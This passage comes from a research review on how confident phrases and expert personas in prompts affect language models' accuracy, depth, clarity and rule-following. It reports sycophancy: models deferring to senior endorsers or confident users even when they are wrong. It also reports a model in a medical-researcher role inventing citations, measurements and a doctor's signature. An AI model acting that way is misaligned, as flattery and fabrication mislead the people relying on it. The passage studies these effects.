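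All the models wrote the buggy line much more often than the fixed one. Which version appeared in the corpus doesn't fully explain this. Al-Kaswan and colleagues searched the corpus for both versions and found only the fix for 14% of the pairs, only the bug for 7%, both for 13% and neither for 67%. The models favoured the bug in every group. They favoured it even more when the corpus contained only the bug, and only slightly less when it contained only the fix.

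Part of the result is expected, because each bug is one that a programmer wrote after exactly the code that precedes it in the test. A model that predicts well what programmers write should therefore make the same mistake fairly often. The fixes also tend to be longer than the bugs, and longer lines are harder to reproduce exactly. When only the least probable token in each version was compared, the fix scored higher in 68% to 79% of pairs. Results on measures that used every token were closer to even and sometimes favoured the bug.

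Together, the code experiments suggest that showing quality in a prompt works better than claiming it, but within limits. Models do not reliably react to every flaw in a prompt, and ordinary code that looks like a decent programmer's work can still lead a model to make that programmer's typical mistakes.

### What newer models do with confident phrases

GPT-3 is six years old, and most people who type confident phrases into prompts today use chat models. The further training that produces a chat model changes how often the model writes such phrases itself. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that the base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 wrote more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the versions trained on human ratings did the opposite. They traced the change to the ratings. A program trained to imitate human raters scored plain statements 4.03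 on average, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86.

In the same study, nine models answered difficult multiple-choice questions and stated how sure they were. Confident answers were right 53% of the time and doubtful ones 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. Confidence went with accuracy here but with error in the GPT-3 experiment. The results are compatible because the models wrote the confidence phrases here, whereas the prompts supplied them in the GPT-3 experiment. When a model writes "I'm certain" itself, the phrase can depend on how strongly the question points to one answer, but the same phrase added to every question gives no information about that.

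Newer models do respond to the rank of the person endorsing an answer. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) added a suggested answer to questions in mathematics, law and medicine and attributed it to people ranging from high-school students to professors and from medical students to board-certified physicians. The more senior the endorser, the more a correct suggestion raised accuracy and the more a wrong one lowered it. On one set of medical questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 54% of the time without a suggestion. Its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points when the least expert endorser suggested a wrong answer and by 36 points when the most expert did.

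These models evidently learned to associate expertise with being right, and that association is usually sound. But the endorsement influences the answer even when no physician gave it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) also cites earlier studies in which models could become more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with the user) when the prompt expressed greater certainty or gave the user a role with authority. A confident phrase may therefore help a newer model when the answer it accompanies is correct, but it makes a mistake harder to correct.

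## Expert roles given to chat models and the share of correct answers

People who use chat models rarely put a byline at the top of a document. They give the model an expert role, or persona, by typing "You are a physicist" before their question. Because this is an instruction, counting bylines on the web can't show how the model will respond to it. Since 2023, researchers have tested the effect directly many times by asking models questions with known answers, with and without the role, and counting the correct answers. The results range from gains of up to 60 percentage points to losses of more than 50.

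### The first reports of large gains

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertPrompting*, had GPT-3.5 write a description of a suitable expert for each of 52,000 instructions, after showing it three examples. For "Describe the structure of an atom", it described a physicist who specialises in atomic structure. GPT-3.5 then answered each instruction with the description in its prompt. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with ones GPT-3.5 wrote without an expert description. It preferred the expert answer 48.5% of the time and the ordinary answer 23% of the time.

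Nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The expert answers were also 28% longer, averaging 138 words against 108. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tested the same technique on reasoning questions with known answers. Accuracy rose by 1% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reported the largest early gains in accuracy. The researchers tested gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, on twelve sets of reasoning questions. For arithmetic, they told the model that it was an excellent math teacher who always taught problems correctly. They sampled several replies in which the model accepted the role, chose the most immersive one, and put the role message and the chosen reply before every question. Accuracy rose on ten of the twelve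 sets and was already above 97% on the other two.

The biggest improvement was on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several names joined together, where giving the model the role of a teacher raised the score from 23.8% to 84.2%. With the role, the model went through the names one by one instead of answering at once. Adding "Let's think step by step" instead of a role raised the score to 53.2%. That sentence beat the role on the two other sets where the model didn't normally write out its steps, with scores of 98.8% against 89.4% for keeping track of a flipped coin and 73.5% against 67.7% for keeping track of swapped objects.

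On the nine sets where the model already wrote out its steps, the role added about three points on average. Kong and colleagues conclude that a role works as an indirect request for step-by-step reasoning. This benefit doesn't require the role to be that of an expert.

They also compared roles on two sets of arithmetic problems, AQuA (254 multiple-choice algebra questions) and SVAMP (1,000 short word problems):

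| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Math teacher | 63.8% | 83.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% | 82.3% |
| Police officer | 59.8% | 82.3% |
| Farmer | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| Doctor | 56.3% | 74.4% |
| Writer | 55.5% | 82.0% |
| None | 53.5% | 75.3% |
| Careless student | 51.6% | 68.7% |
| Math beginner | 45.3% | 72.9% |

The mathematician role got one more question right than the farmer role on each set. AQuA has 254 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of about six points either way, so the order of its upper rows means little. The bottom rows are more informative because they suggest that the model can answer badly when a role calls for it. A role can make a model perform below its ability much more easily than above it.

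Accuracy on AQuA was 57.1% with "You are a math teacher" and 60.2% with a version that added "excellent" and "always teach your students math problems correctly", a difference of eight questions. The second version also told the model that the user was a student, so the praise may not account for the whole difference. Among other models, Llama 2 70B improved by 0.1 to 7 points on four sets of questions, and Vicuna 33B changed by −0.6 to +3 points on five.

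Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, tested whether the expert's subject matters. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects at levels from elementary school to professional exams. They asked Vicuna-13B, a small open chat model, which answer it would choose if it were, for example, a high school computer science expert. The model answered more questions correctly when the expert's field matched the subject of the question than when it didn't.

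The experiment doesn't show that either role did better than no role, because it didn't include that comparison, as Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues later pointed out in *Principled Personas* (2025). They reviewed 21 papers that used roles to improve performance. Several also lacked a comparison with no role, and 15 had tested only OpenAI's models.

### 162 roles and no improvement

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, compared prompts that included a role with prompts that contained only the question. They used 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and most of the rest were relationships such as mother, friend or boss. Some prompts gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others gave it to the user ("You are talking to a lawyer"). They tested nine chat models from four families (Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5),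 with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, on 2,410 MMLU questions balanced across 26 subjects.

No role gave significantly higher accuracy than the question alone. Most made no detectable difference, and some lowered accuracy, such as "ecologist" on Mistral. Larger models did not respond more to good roles. The number of roles that lowered accuracy was higher for Llama 3 70B than for the smaller Llama, while the 7-billion and 72-billion versions of Qwen2.5 showed no significant effect for any of the 162 roles. Telling the model whom it was talking to worked slightly better than telling it who it was, which is hard to explain if roles work by bringing out the model's own expertise.

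Matching the role to the subject raised the share of correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points, or about ten questions out of 2,410. The lawyer role produced slightly more correct answers to law questions than the doctor role did. This agrees with the result of Salewski and colleagues, but also shows how small the benefit may be.

Zheng and colleagues then tried choosing a different role for each question. Accuracy rose significantly when they used the correct answers to pick a role that had led to the right one. They take this as a sign that some role can produce the right answer to each question, but repeated guessing would also raise accuracy. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options and makes a fresh guess for each role. At least one of ten roles would give the right answer 94% of the time, and with 162 roles this would practically always happen. The model's real answers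 vary much less from role to role, but any variation raises this kind of score.

A fairer test chooses the role without seeing the answer. Zheng and colleagues trained one classifier to predict the best role for a question, and another to identify the question's subject so that they could use the role that had done best in that subject. They also tried the role whose prompt was closest in meaning to the question. Most of these methods did barely better than choosing a role at random, and on Qwen they did worse. If particular roles gave a consistent benefit, at least one of these methods should have detected it.

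A role can change many answers without changing average accuracy, for example by correcting 30 and spoiling 30 others. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) warns that averages can make roles look less influential than they are. But to benefit from the corrections, a user needs a way to tell in advance which questions the role will help with.

### What an expert role ought to do

Luz de Araujo and colleagues set three requirements for how a role should affect a model. The first, expertise advantage, is that expert roles do no harm. Such roles needn't raise accuracy, because a good model should do its best without being told that it is an expert. The second, robustness, is that irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour make no difference. The third, fidelity, is that accuracy follows the level of knowledge the role describes.

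They measured fidelity with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between the expected order of the roles and the order of their scores. For example, if an expert in history, an expert in ancient history and an expert in Minoan civilisation answer a question about Minoan Crete, accuracy is expected to rise in that order. If it does, τ is 1. If one neighbouring pair is swapped, τ is one third, and if the order is fully reversed, τ is −1.

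The test covered nine open chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They answered 21,575 questions in 27 tasks, mostly on mathematics, logic and academic subjects.

| Requirement | What the researchers compared | How often models met it |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise advantage | Accuracy with an expert role and with no role | On 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert |
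| Robustness | No role and the worst of 12 names, or the worst of 6 colours | A significant effect, usually harmful, on 14% to 59% of tasks |
| Fidelity to education | Six levels, from uneducated to graduate | On 51% to 88% of tasks for the largest Llama and Gemma models; mostly no detectable pattern for the others |
| Fidelity to subject | Experts in the same, a related or an unrelated subject | Mostly no detectable pattern |
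| Fidelity to specialisation | Broad, focused and niche experts | No detectable pattern on 74% to 88% of tasks |

The figures for expertise advantage overstate how much expert roles help, because they count a task as a success even if the role made no detectable difference. In the best case, Llama 3.1 70B never did significantly worse with an expert written for the question, and did significantly better on 37% of tasks with focused experts. Gemma 2 27B, given niche experts, did worse on 22% of tasks and better on 11%.

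Pooled over all models and tasks, the focused and niche expert roles brought significant gains, but hand-written roles for a whole task, such as "an expert in biology", did not. This is some of the best evidence that expert roles can raise accuracy. However, Gemma 2 27B wrote the specific roles after reading each question, so describing the right specialist might have given a hint to a smaller model that wouldn't have recognised the topic. Larger models gained more from these roles than smaller ones did, which counts against that explanation.

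In the robustness results, telling a model that its name was Gustavo or that its favourite colour was green could lower its accuracy, in the worst case by almost 30 points. Some of these apparent failures are due to chance, because the measure picks the worst of several names or colours. But a pooled analysis that didn't pick the worst role also found significant drops. On 3% to 14% of tasks, the model did better with each of the irrelevant details than with no role, so irrelevant details also seem to help sometimes.

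The effects of the relevant attributes were small by comparison. Each step up in education was associated with a gain of 0.7 percentage points, each step up in specialisation with 0.8, and each step closer to the right subject with 0.2. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried to make models more robust by telling them to ignore irrelevant attributes, or by having them answer without a role and then revise the answer in character. These methods worked only for the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and made the smaller ones worse.

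### Longer roles and lower scores

The most negative results come from Hu, Rostami and Thomason (*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, 2026). They tested six models, all small by current standards. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B are ordinary chat models, Mixtral combines eight networks of about 7 billion parameters each, and the last two were trained to imitate the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

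The twelve roles were eight experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and writing, plus a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. Each role came in three lengths. The shortest mathematician prompt is "You are a mathematician." The longest is about 150 tokens and describes someone who double-checks every operation and values accuracy above everything.

On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with the shortest expert role and 66.3% with the longest. The full test has 14,042 questions, so the two roles led to roughly 500 and 740 extra wrong answers, far more than chance would produce. The role prompts with the most praise and the most promises of precision did worst.

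Hu and colleagues also included a control that most earlier studies lacked, the average result over all twelve roles regardless of the question's subject. The table compares this average with the result for the expert matched to the subject, for the five models they tested throughout the study. MT-Bench is a set of 80 open-ended questions, and another model, Qwen3-32B, scored each answer from 1 to 10.

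| Model | MMLU: no role | MMLU: average role | MMLU: matched role | MT-Bench: no role | MT-Bench: average role | MT-Bench: matched role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% | 7.56 | 7.61 | 7.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.36 | 7.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% | 7.23 | 7.42 | 7.46 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 6.51 | 6.75 | 6.73 |
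| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 6.78 | 6.73 | 6.73 |

On MMLU, all five models scored highest with no role. Across the models, the matched role averaged 51.7% correct and the average role 51.8%, so matching made almost no difference overall, although it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by two points.

Some of these losses are suspiciously large. Llama 3.1 8B got 77.3% of the social science questions right without a role but only 21.8% with the matched role, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Hu and colleagues had no social scientist role, so the matched role here was the helpful assistant rather than an expert. Being called a helpful assistant wouldn't make a model lose its knowledge of economics, so the scoring method may be to blame. It compared the probabilities of the letters A to D immediately after the question, and a long system message could disturb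 those probabilities without affecting what the model would write if it could answer freely. Even an empty system message lowered this model's score by four points.

Hu and colleagues have a different explanation, based on what models learn at each stage of training. They expect roles to harm recall of facts but help with tone, format and safety.

Their MT-Bench results by category are most often at issue. For Qwen2.5-7B, the matched role lowered the coding score by 0.65 and raised the scores for reasoning by 0.40, science and engineering by 0.60, and extraction (pulling information out of a text) by 0.65. But each category has only ten questions, so a 6.5-point change in the score of a single answer can move the average by 0.65. In one of their examples, Mistral 7B scored 9 on a question about dice when it had no role and 1.5 when it was given the role of a mathematician.

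The reported uncertainty on the coding scores (±0.58 without the role and ±1.0 with it) is as large as the change. The extraction figure is even less reliable, because the paper's full table of results shows a gain of only 0.20 for the matched role and 0.55 for the average role. The only clear MT-Bench result among the ordinary chat models is that Mistral 7B's score fell in all eight categories with a matched role, most of all in mathematics (from 9.05 to 6.10).

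The average-role control matters most for the two reasoning models. On reasoning questions, R1-Llama-8B scored 5.35 with no role, 6.24 with the average role and 6.35 with the matched one. On coding questions, R1-Qwen-7B scored 5.10, 6.33 and 6.55. Without the control, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the matched expert role, but most of it also appeared with the average role. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models respond to any long, structured context with more of the reasoning they were trained to produce.

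A role did have a strong effect when the goal was to change a model's behaviour. The safety monitor role raised refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, from 42 to 56 of its 79 prompts (53.2% to 70.9%). The two reasoning models refused almost none of them, whatever their role, apparently because their extra training had removed this behaviour.

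Hu and colleagues used these findings to build PRISM, which applies roles selectively. The model writes questions for each of the twelve roles, answers them with and without the role, and judges which answer is better. PRISM then trains a small add-on to reproduce the winning answers without the role in the prompt, and a switch that decides for each question whether to use the add-on. On a combined score out of 100, PRISM raised Qwen2.5-7B from 71.8 to 73.5, Mistral 7B from 79.9 to 81.5 and Llama 3.1 8B from 67.5 to 70.3. These gains are tentative because more than half of the score comes from the MT-Bench categories with ten questions each.

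For Qwen2.5-7B, the switch learned to use the add-on for about 6% of MMLU questions, compared with 73% to 78% of the safety prompts. For the reasoning models, it sent at least 97% of all questions to the unmodified model.

While building PRISM, Hu and colleagues also found a problem with using a model as the judge. When Mistral 7B scored answers one at a time, it rated the answers it had written as a mathematician higher in 68 of 100 cases, although the independent judge's mathematics scores fell by almost three points with that role. It gave high ratings to long, step-by-step answers even when they were wrong. The team then showed it both answers together, in both orders. Xu and colleagues had also shown GPT-4 both answers, in random order, which should reduce this bias, but longer answers may still have had an advantage.

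### Why the studies disagree

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the most recent report of large gains, shows several of the causes at once. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues tested 20 chat models on seven sets of questions. They told each model that it was an expert in one of eight roles, such as mathematician or polymath, and asked it to use that expertise to think step by step. They compared this with the question alone and with "Let's think step by step", and report gains of up to 44 points.

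Gemma 3 12B scored 23.2% on AQuA with the plain step-by-step sentence and 67.3% with the role. AQuA questions have five options, so 23.2% is close to guessing. The older and smaller Gemma 2 9B scored over 50% with the same prompts, so something other than a lack of ability must have held the newer model back. One possible cause is the program that extracted the answers. It looked for the first capital letter from A to E, so it could record the ordinary word "A" as an answer. If so, the role could have raised the score greatly by changing the layout of the replies, without improving the model's algebra.

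The same mechanism can cause large losses. On OpenBookQA, a set of common-sense science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 88.6% with the question alone to 36.8% with the best expert role. It also fell to 47.6% with "Let's think step by step", so most of the loss was not due to the claim of expertise.

Khan and colleagues also chose the winner after seeing the scores. For each open model and question set, they tried two roles, each in three positions in the prompt, and reported only the best of the six results. If all eight prompts (these six and the two without a role) were equally good, one of the six role prompts would score highest three times in four, because there are more of them. The role prompts actually beat the better of the two others in about two thirds of cases, so we can't tell from the published scores whether roles had a modest benefit or none.

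The same selection affects their test of the word "expert". Removing the word or replacing it with "top" usually lowered accuracy by a few points, and replacing it with "amateur" usually lowered it more. But the version with "expert" had been chosen because it scored best among several prompts, and the best score tends to be partly luck, so chance may explain some of the drop. Odd roles gave mixed results. On AQuA, GPT-4o-mini scored 78.7% with its best expert role, 79.5% as a politician and 20.1% as a poet.

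In a rough comparison on two of the question sets, expert roles also helped newer models less. In 2023, the teacher role improved gpt-3.5-turbo's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 76.0% to 78.2%. Khan and colleagues tested five newer OpenAI models on GSM8K, and in four of them the best expert role scored 0.6 to 1.4 points below the better of the prompts without one. On AQuA, the role raised gpt-3.5-turbo's score by ten points, GPT-4o's by about eight and GPT-4.1's by about two. Newer models tend to write out their steps unprompted, which leaves less for a role to add.

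Kong and colleagues got better results from longer, more immersive role prompts, while Hu and colleagues got worse results from them. The scoring may explain the difference, because Kong and colleagues let the model work through the problem, whereas on MMLU Hu and colleagues read off the probabilities of the four answer letters. If a long role mainly leads a model to reason at length, it can help only when the model can write out its reasoning.

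Salewski, Zheng and Luz de Araujo, each with colleagues, found that matching the expert to the subject has a more consistent effect, though a small one. A study that compares a physicist prompt with a poet prompt on physics questions will find that expertise helps, but the physicist prompt might score the same as the question asked without a role.

Many of the experiments were also too small to detect effects of this size. If a role changes whether the answer is correct on 5% of questions and produces a net gain of one percentage point, researchers would need about 4,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. AQuA has 254, so a significant result on AQuA alone is likely to be either a large effect, such as a change in the style of reasoning, or an overestimate of a small one. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes the effects of roles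 on benchmark accuracy as often small, uneven from question to question and hard to predict, and studies other qualities of the answers instead.

### The models that researchers tested

Almost all of this evidence concerns small or older models. Zheng, Luz de Araujo and their colleagues used only open models and reached 70 billion parameters with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, both released in 2024. Hu and colleagues warn that the effects they found may be larger or smaller in models of 70 billion parameters or more. The newest commercial model in any of the main accuracy studies is GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Khan and colleagues tested it with only two roles for each set of questions, the one that had worked best on the much smaller GPT-4o-mini and the one that GPT-4.1 itself had most often named as suitable.

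The largest gap in these experiments is in their coverage of reasoning models, which are further trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Khan and colleagues left them out and call the effect of roles on them unexplored. Hu and colleagues tested only two small imitations of DeepSeek-R1. If expert roles help mainly by getting a model to reason, a full-size reasoning model should gain very little from them, but none of these experiments tests that prediction. The only recent frontier model used in them, Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, wrote the role descriptions for Hu and colleagues but answered none of the questions.

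## What expert roles change besides correctness, and why

A multiple-choice question is scored on a single letter, but most people who type prompts like "act as a cardiologist" want an explanation, a plan or a piece of code. A role can change how detailed and readable such an answer is, and whether it follows the requested format, even if the share of correct statements stays the same.

### The same task with and without the role

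*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* reports the broadest comparison. From two public collections of chatbot logs, the researchers picked real conversations in which the user assigned a role and then made a substantial request. They wrote each request in two versions, one with the role ("approach this as a data scientist") and one without it. Both versions included the same one to three rules that a program could check, such as a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. Eight models each answered about 1,340 requests in both versions, and another model, playing the user, continued each conversation for up to five turns.

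The largest Qwen3.5 model then judged the answers against checklists of three to seven yes-or-no questions. It wrote the questions without seeing the role and used the same ones for both versions. "Expert depth" includes setting priorities and discussing trade-offs or unusual cases. "Procedure" covers whether a plan, table or program is complete enough to use. The table shows how much the role changed each score, on a scale where the top score of five equals 100 points. A negative figure for unsupported detail means the answers got worse in this respect.

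| Model | Expert depth | Procedure | Unsupported detail | Followed every rule, without and with the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | +19.8 | +13.7 | −2.45 | 77% → 52% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +18.5 | +12.5 | −1.60 | 80% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | +19.6 | +12.5 | +0.05 | 80% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −0.67 | 85% → 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +0.91 | 78% → 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −0.95 | 75% → 58% |
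| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −1.59 | 89% → 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −0.84 | 89% → 59% |

The scores run from 1 to 5, so a gain of 20 points means the answers satisfied about 25 percentage points more of the checklist. The smallest Qwen model went from satisfying 39% of the depth questions to satisfying 64%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 56%, although it had as much room to improve as Gemini 3 Flash, which rose from 57% to 70%.

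The size of these gains is uncertain. Four judges rescored 200 pairs of answers by the largest Qwen model. On the five-point scale, the depth gain was 0.35 with the Qwen judge, 0.37 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.28 with GPT-5.4, but only 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8. The Qwen judge's scores had shown a gain of 0.96 for this model on the full set of tasks, so the estimate also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Procedure scores improved with all four judges, by 0.49 to 0.63. The judges' scores differed on whether the role made the answers' factual claims more or less correct.

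Three human annotators scored 100 pairs without knowing which answers came from a role, and they agreed with the Qwen judge about as well as with one another. This suggests that the judge applied the checklists properly, but it doesn't show that a cardiologist would find the same answers deep, because the annotators used those checklists too.

Answers with a role were also longer, which gave them more chances to satisfy a checklist. For the Qwen models, the average depth gain was 0.97 overall, but 0.46 among pairs of similar length and 0.36 after a statistical adjustment for length. At least half of the gain was therefore associated with the extra length.

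The role had its largest and most uniform effect on how often models broke the rules, which rose by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. The increase was largest for rules about the body of the text, such as required words and word counts. In one case, a user asked for a search pattern to find mentions of a thirteenth-month salary in German, and wanted a reply without commas. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. As an "analyst", it added an introduction and a note saying that the pattern had no commas, as instructed, but the whole reply contained four.

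The researchers think that a professional's habit of explaining things competes with the rules. The drop barely changed when they adjusted for length, so length alone doesn't explain it. But with a role, a model with 4 billion parameters and GPT-5.4 scored suspiciously close to each other, within six points, so the way the researchers built the role prompts may have contributed to the drop.

### Unsupported details

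The study's evidence that expert roles make models invent facts is much weaker than its evidence that they make models break rules, though its abstract reports that roles increase "unsupported real-world specificity". Changes in the pass rate on the relevant checklist questions ranged from −2.45 to +0.91 points. Two of the Qwen models showed no significant change, GPT-5.4 improved, and the worst-affected model fell from 91% to 88%.

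The measure doesn't detect falsehood either. The judge looked for citations, statistics, names, quotations and web addresses that had no support in the prompt or the conversation, and it never looked anything up. It could therefore count a correct reference to a real trial against an answer, while ignoring a false statement that has no such details, such as "antibiotics cure flu".

The researchers read 321 failures by the largest Qwen model in a role, which made up 7.3% of its responses. About a third involved statistics, and a quarter involved names of people, institutions and the like. In the most extreme example, a user asked for a long medical case study of a named woman with hip and spine problems, including references to photographs. Without a role, the model refused, partly because the photographs didn't exist. As a "medical researcher", it supplied the angles of both hip sockets,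 cited a 2022 article by Smith and Doe, and included the signature of a Dr. A. Vance. Its depth score rose from 1 to 5, and its score for avoiding unsupported detail fell from 5 to 2.6. A refusal gets a perfect score for avoiding unsupported detail, so part of the drop seen with roles may come from answering at all.

Other results do suggest a real increase. When the judge compared two answers directly, it favoured the one with the role on this quality only 22% to 36% of the time in the six models with reported comparisons. In the rescoring, the decline was smallest with the Qwen judge (0.02 on the five-point scale) and largest with Claude Opus 4.8 (0.20), so the main table may understate the problem.

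Among the Qwen models, the decline disappeared after adjustment for answer length. Roles seem to make answers longer, and longer answers have more room for unsupported figures. The user still receives those figures, but asking for a shorter answer might remove as many of them as dropping the role would.

### Depth against clarity

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* compares four ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,140 open-ended questions. The researchers wrote 38 detailed role prompts for medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including how relevant and up to date they were, without being shown which prompt had produced them.

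| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth | Safety | Clarity | Average of six qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.69 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| One line, such as "You are an expert economist" | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.63 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Detailed role, matched by similarity of text | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.78 | 4.51 | 4.35 |
| Detailed role, picked by another model from a shortlist | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.81 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

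The average hardly moves because the gain in depth and the loss of clarity nearly cancel. The detailed prompts changed both qualities more than the one-line prompt did, partly because the researchers designed them to encourage professional terminology, which makes answers harder for a layperson to read. But even the one-line prompt made answers deeper and less clear, without changing their accuracy.

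In medicine, the best role prompt averaged 4.46, against 4.39 for the plain question with no role. In psychology, the scores were 4.45 and 4.39. The plain question scored highest in the other four domains, which were finance (4.36), law (4.25), science (4.54) and technology (4.32). The type of question may explain these differences better than the subject does. On requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, the best role prompt scored 4.40 and the plain question 4.38. On requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, the plain question scored 4.44 and no role prompt scored above 4.33.

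These differences are small. On the five-point scale, the best role prompt gained about 0.03 over the plain question on advice and lost about 0.1 on explanations. The averages also give all six qualities equal weight, which a frightened patient or a medical student probably would not do. The researchers wrote the questions to fit the roles, and they warn that a judge model may prefer long, professional-sounding text.

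### The role as evidence about the author

The phrase "by a cardiologist" in a document is evidence about who wrote it, and Marks and colleagues think chat models still choose a character in a similar way. If so, a role should bring the knowledge and habits of its profession, the right profession should do better than the wrong one, and an unflattering role should lower scores.

In one medical experiment, expert roles seemed to give models a profession's habits. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) told five medical language models that they were emergency physicians or nurses, then asked them whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. The roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points on 1,466 emergency patients with suspected strokes, but often lowered it, by about 10 points, on 201 routine cases.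 Someone who mostly sees emergencies might make similar errors on routine cases. But a model could produce both results by answering "emergency care" more often, without better judgement, since most patients with a suspected stroke presumably need it.

The other predictions have less support. In the multiple-choice experiments, matching the expert to the subject made little or no difference to accuracy. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) tested unflattering roles by changing a single word, as in "good student" and "bad student". Llama 3.2 1B, a very small chat model, gave correct answers a probability only 0.27 percentage points lower on average with the negative words than with the positive ones.

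Such weak effects would make sense if, as Kang and colleagues argue, assistant training makes a model much less able to take on whatever personality the context implies.

Measurements inside chat models suggest another reason. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activations of three chat models while they played 275 characters, then calculated the main direction in which the characters' activations differed. Ghosts and bards were at one end, and consultants, reviewers and analysts were at the other, close to the models' default Assistant. The models usually accepted roles such as lawyer or researcher while still identifying themselves as AI.

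The Assistant thus already resembles the person an expert role describes. In the one model family with a public base version, the main directions were nearly the same before the assistant training, so Lu and colleagues think that models learn them from the pretraining corpus. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that the Assistant is a refined version of characters from that corpus, and it would explain why an expert role adds so little. But a consultant and a default Assistant can have similar activations and still know different amounts about the heart, so the similarity doesn't measure expertise directly.

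### The role as an instruction to perform

"You are a cardiologist" could instead work as a request to answer in a certain style. If so, the model's vocabulary, structure and caveats should change while its knowledge stays the same, and the request should compete with other instructions in the prompt. Both the loss of clarity at nearly constant accuracy and the broken rules fit this explanation.

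Hu and colleagues ranked their six models by how strongly developers had trained them to follow system prompts (the instructions that come before the conversation). Models higher in the ranking lost more accuracy with expert roles and also refused more harmful requests when told to act as a safety monitor. A pattern across only six models is weak evidence, but it would be hard to explain if roles merely described an author.

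Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used sparse autoencoders to look for the Assistant inside Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activations into separate features that people can often interpret. They compared the model as itself, in four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and as the writer of a story with characters. In the middle layer they examined, the roles shared 44 of the selected features with the Assistant, while the stories shared 7. The roles kept some of the features that bring out Assistant-like behaviour and added others for tone and concepts such as "teacher". In the middle and later layers, the stories had none of the features that bring out Assistant-like behaviour.

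So a chat model given a role in its prompt acts more like an assistant playing that role than like a character in a document. Danilov and colleagues confirmed their main findings on Llama 3.1 8B, but they tested none of the specialist roles that people usually ask for.

A role also seems not to change what the model treats as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play archetypes and historical people, including Darwin. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. They tested it on false statements that the person being played would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and on others that the person would have rejected.

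With a detailed role prompt, the model took on the identity every time, but the probe's scores for the two kinds of falsehood stayed close together. Even after further training on 300 answers in character, the model defended the person's false beliefs only 14% of the time when challenged, compared with 65% for true ones. A heavier form of character training raised the rate for false beliefs to 62% and moved the probe's scores more.

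This makes it unlikely that a line such as "You are a cardiologist" gives a model new medical beliefs. The line could still select an author for the model to imitate, because a model that predicts Darwin's letters well could also keep track of where Darwin was wrong. Sturgeon and colleagues add that their probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds.

If roles work as performance, models that perform them better should gain more from them, but the results in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* only partly fit this prediction. Llama 3.3 70B scored lowest on adopting its role's perspective (47 out of 100) and gained almost no depth, while the Qwen models scored 71 to 80 and gained the most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar scores (70 and 68), but only GPT-5.4 gained depth.

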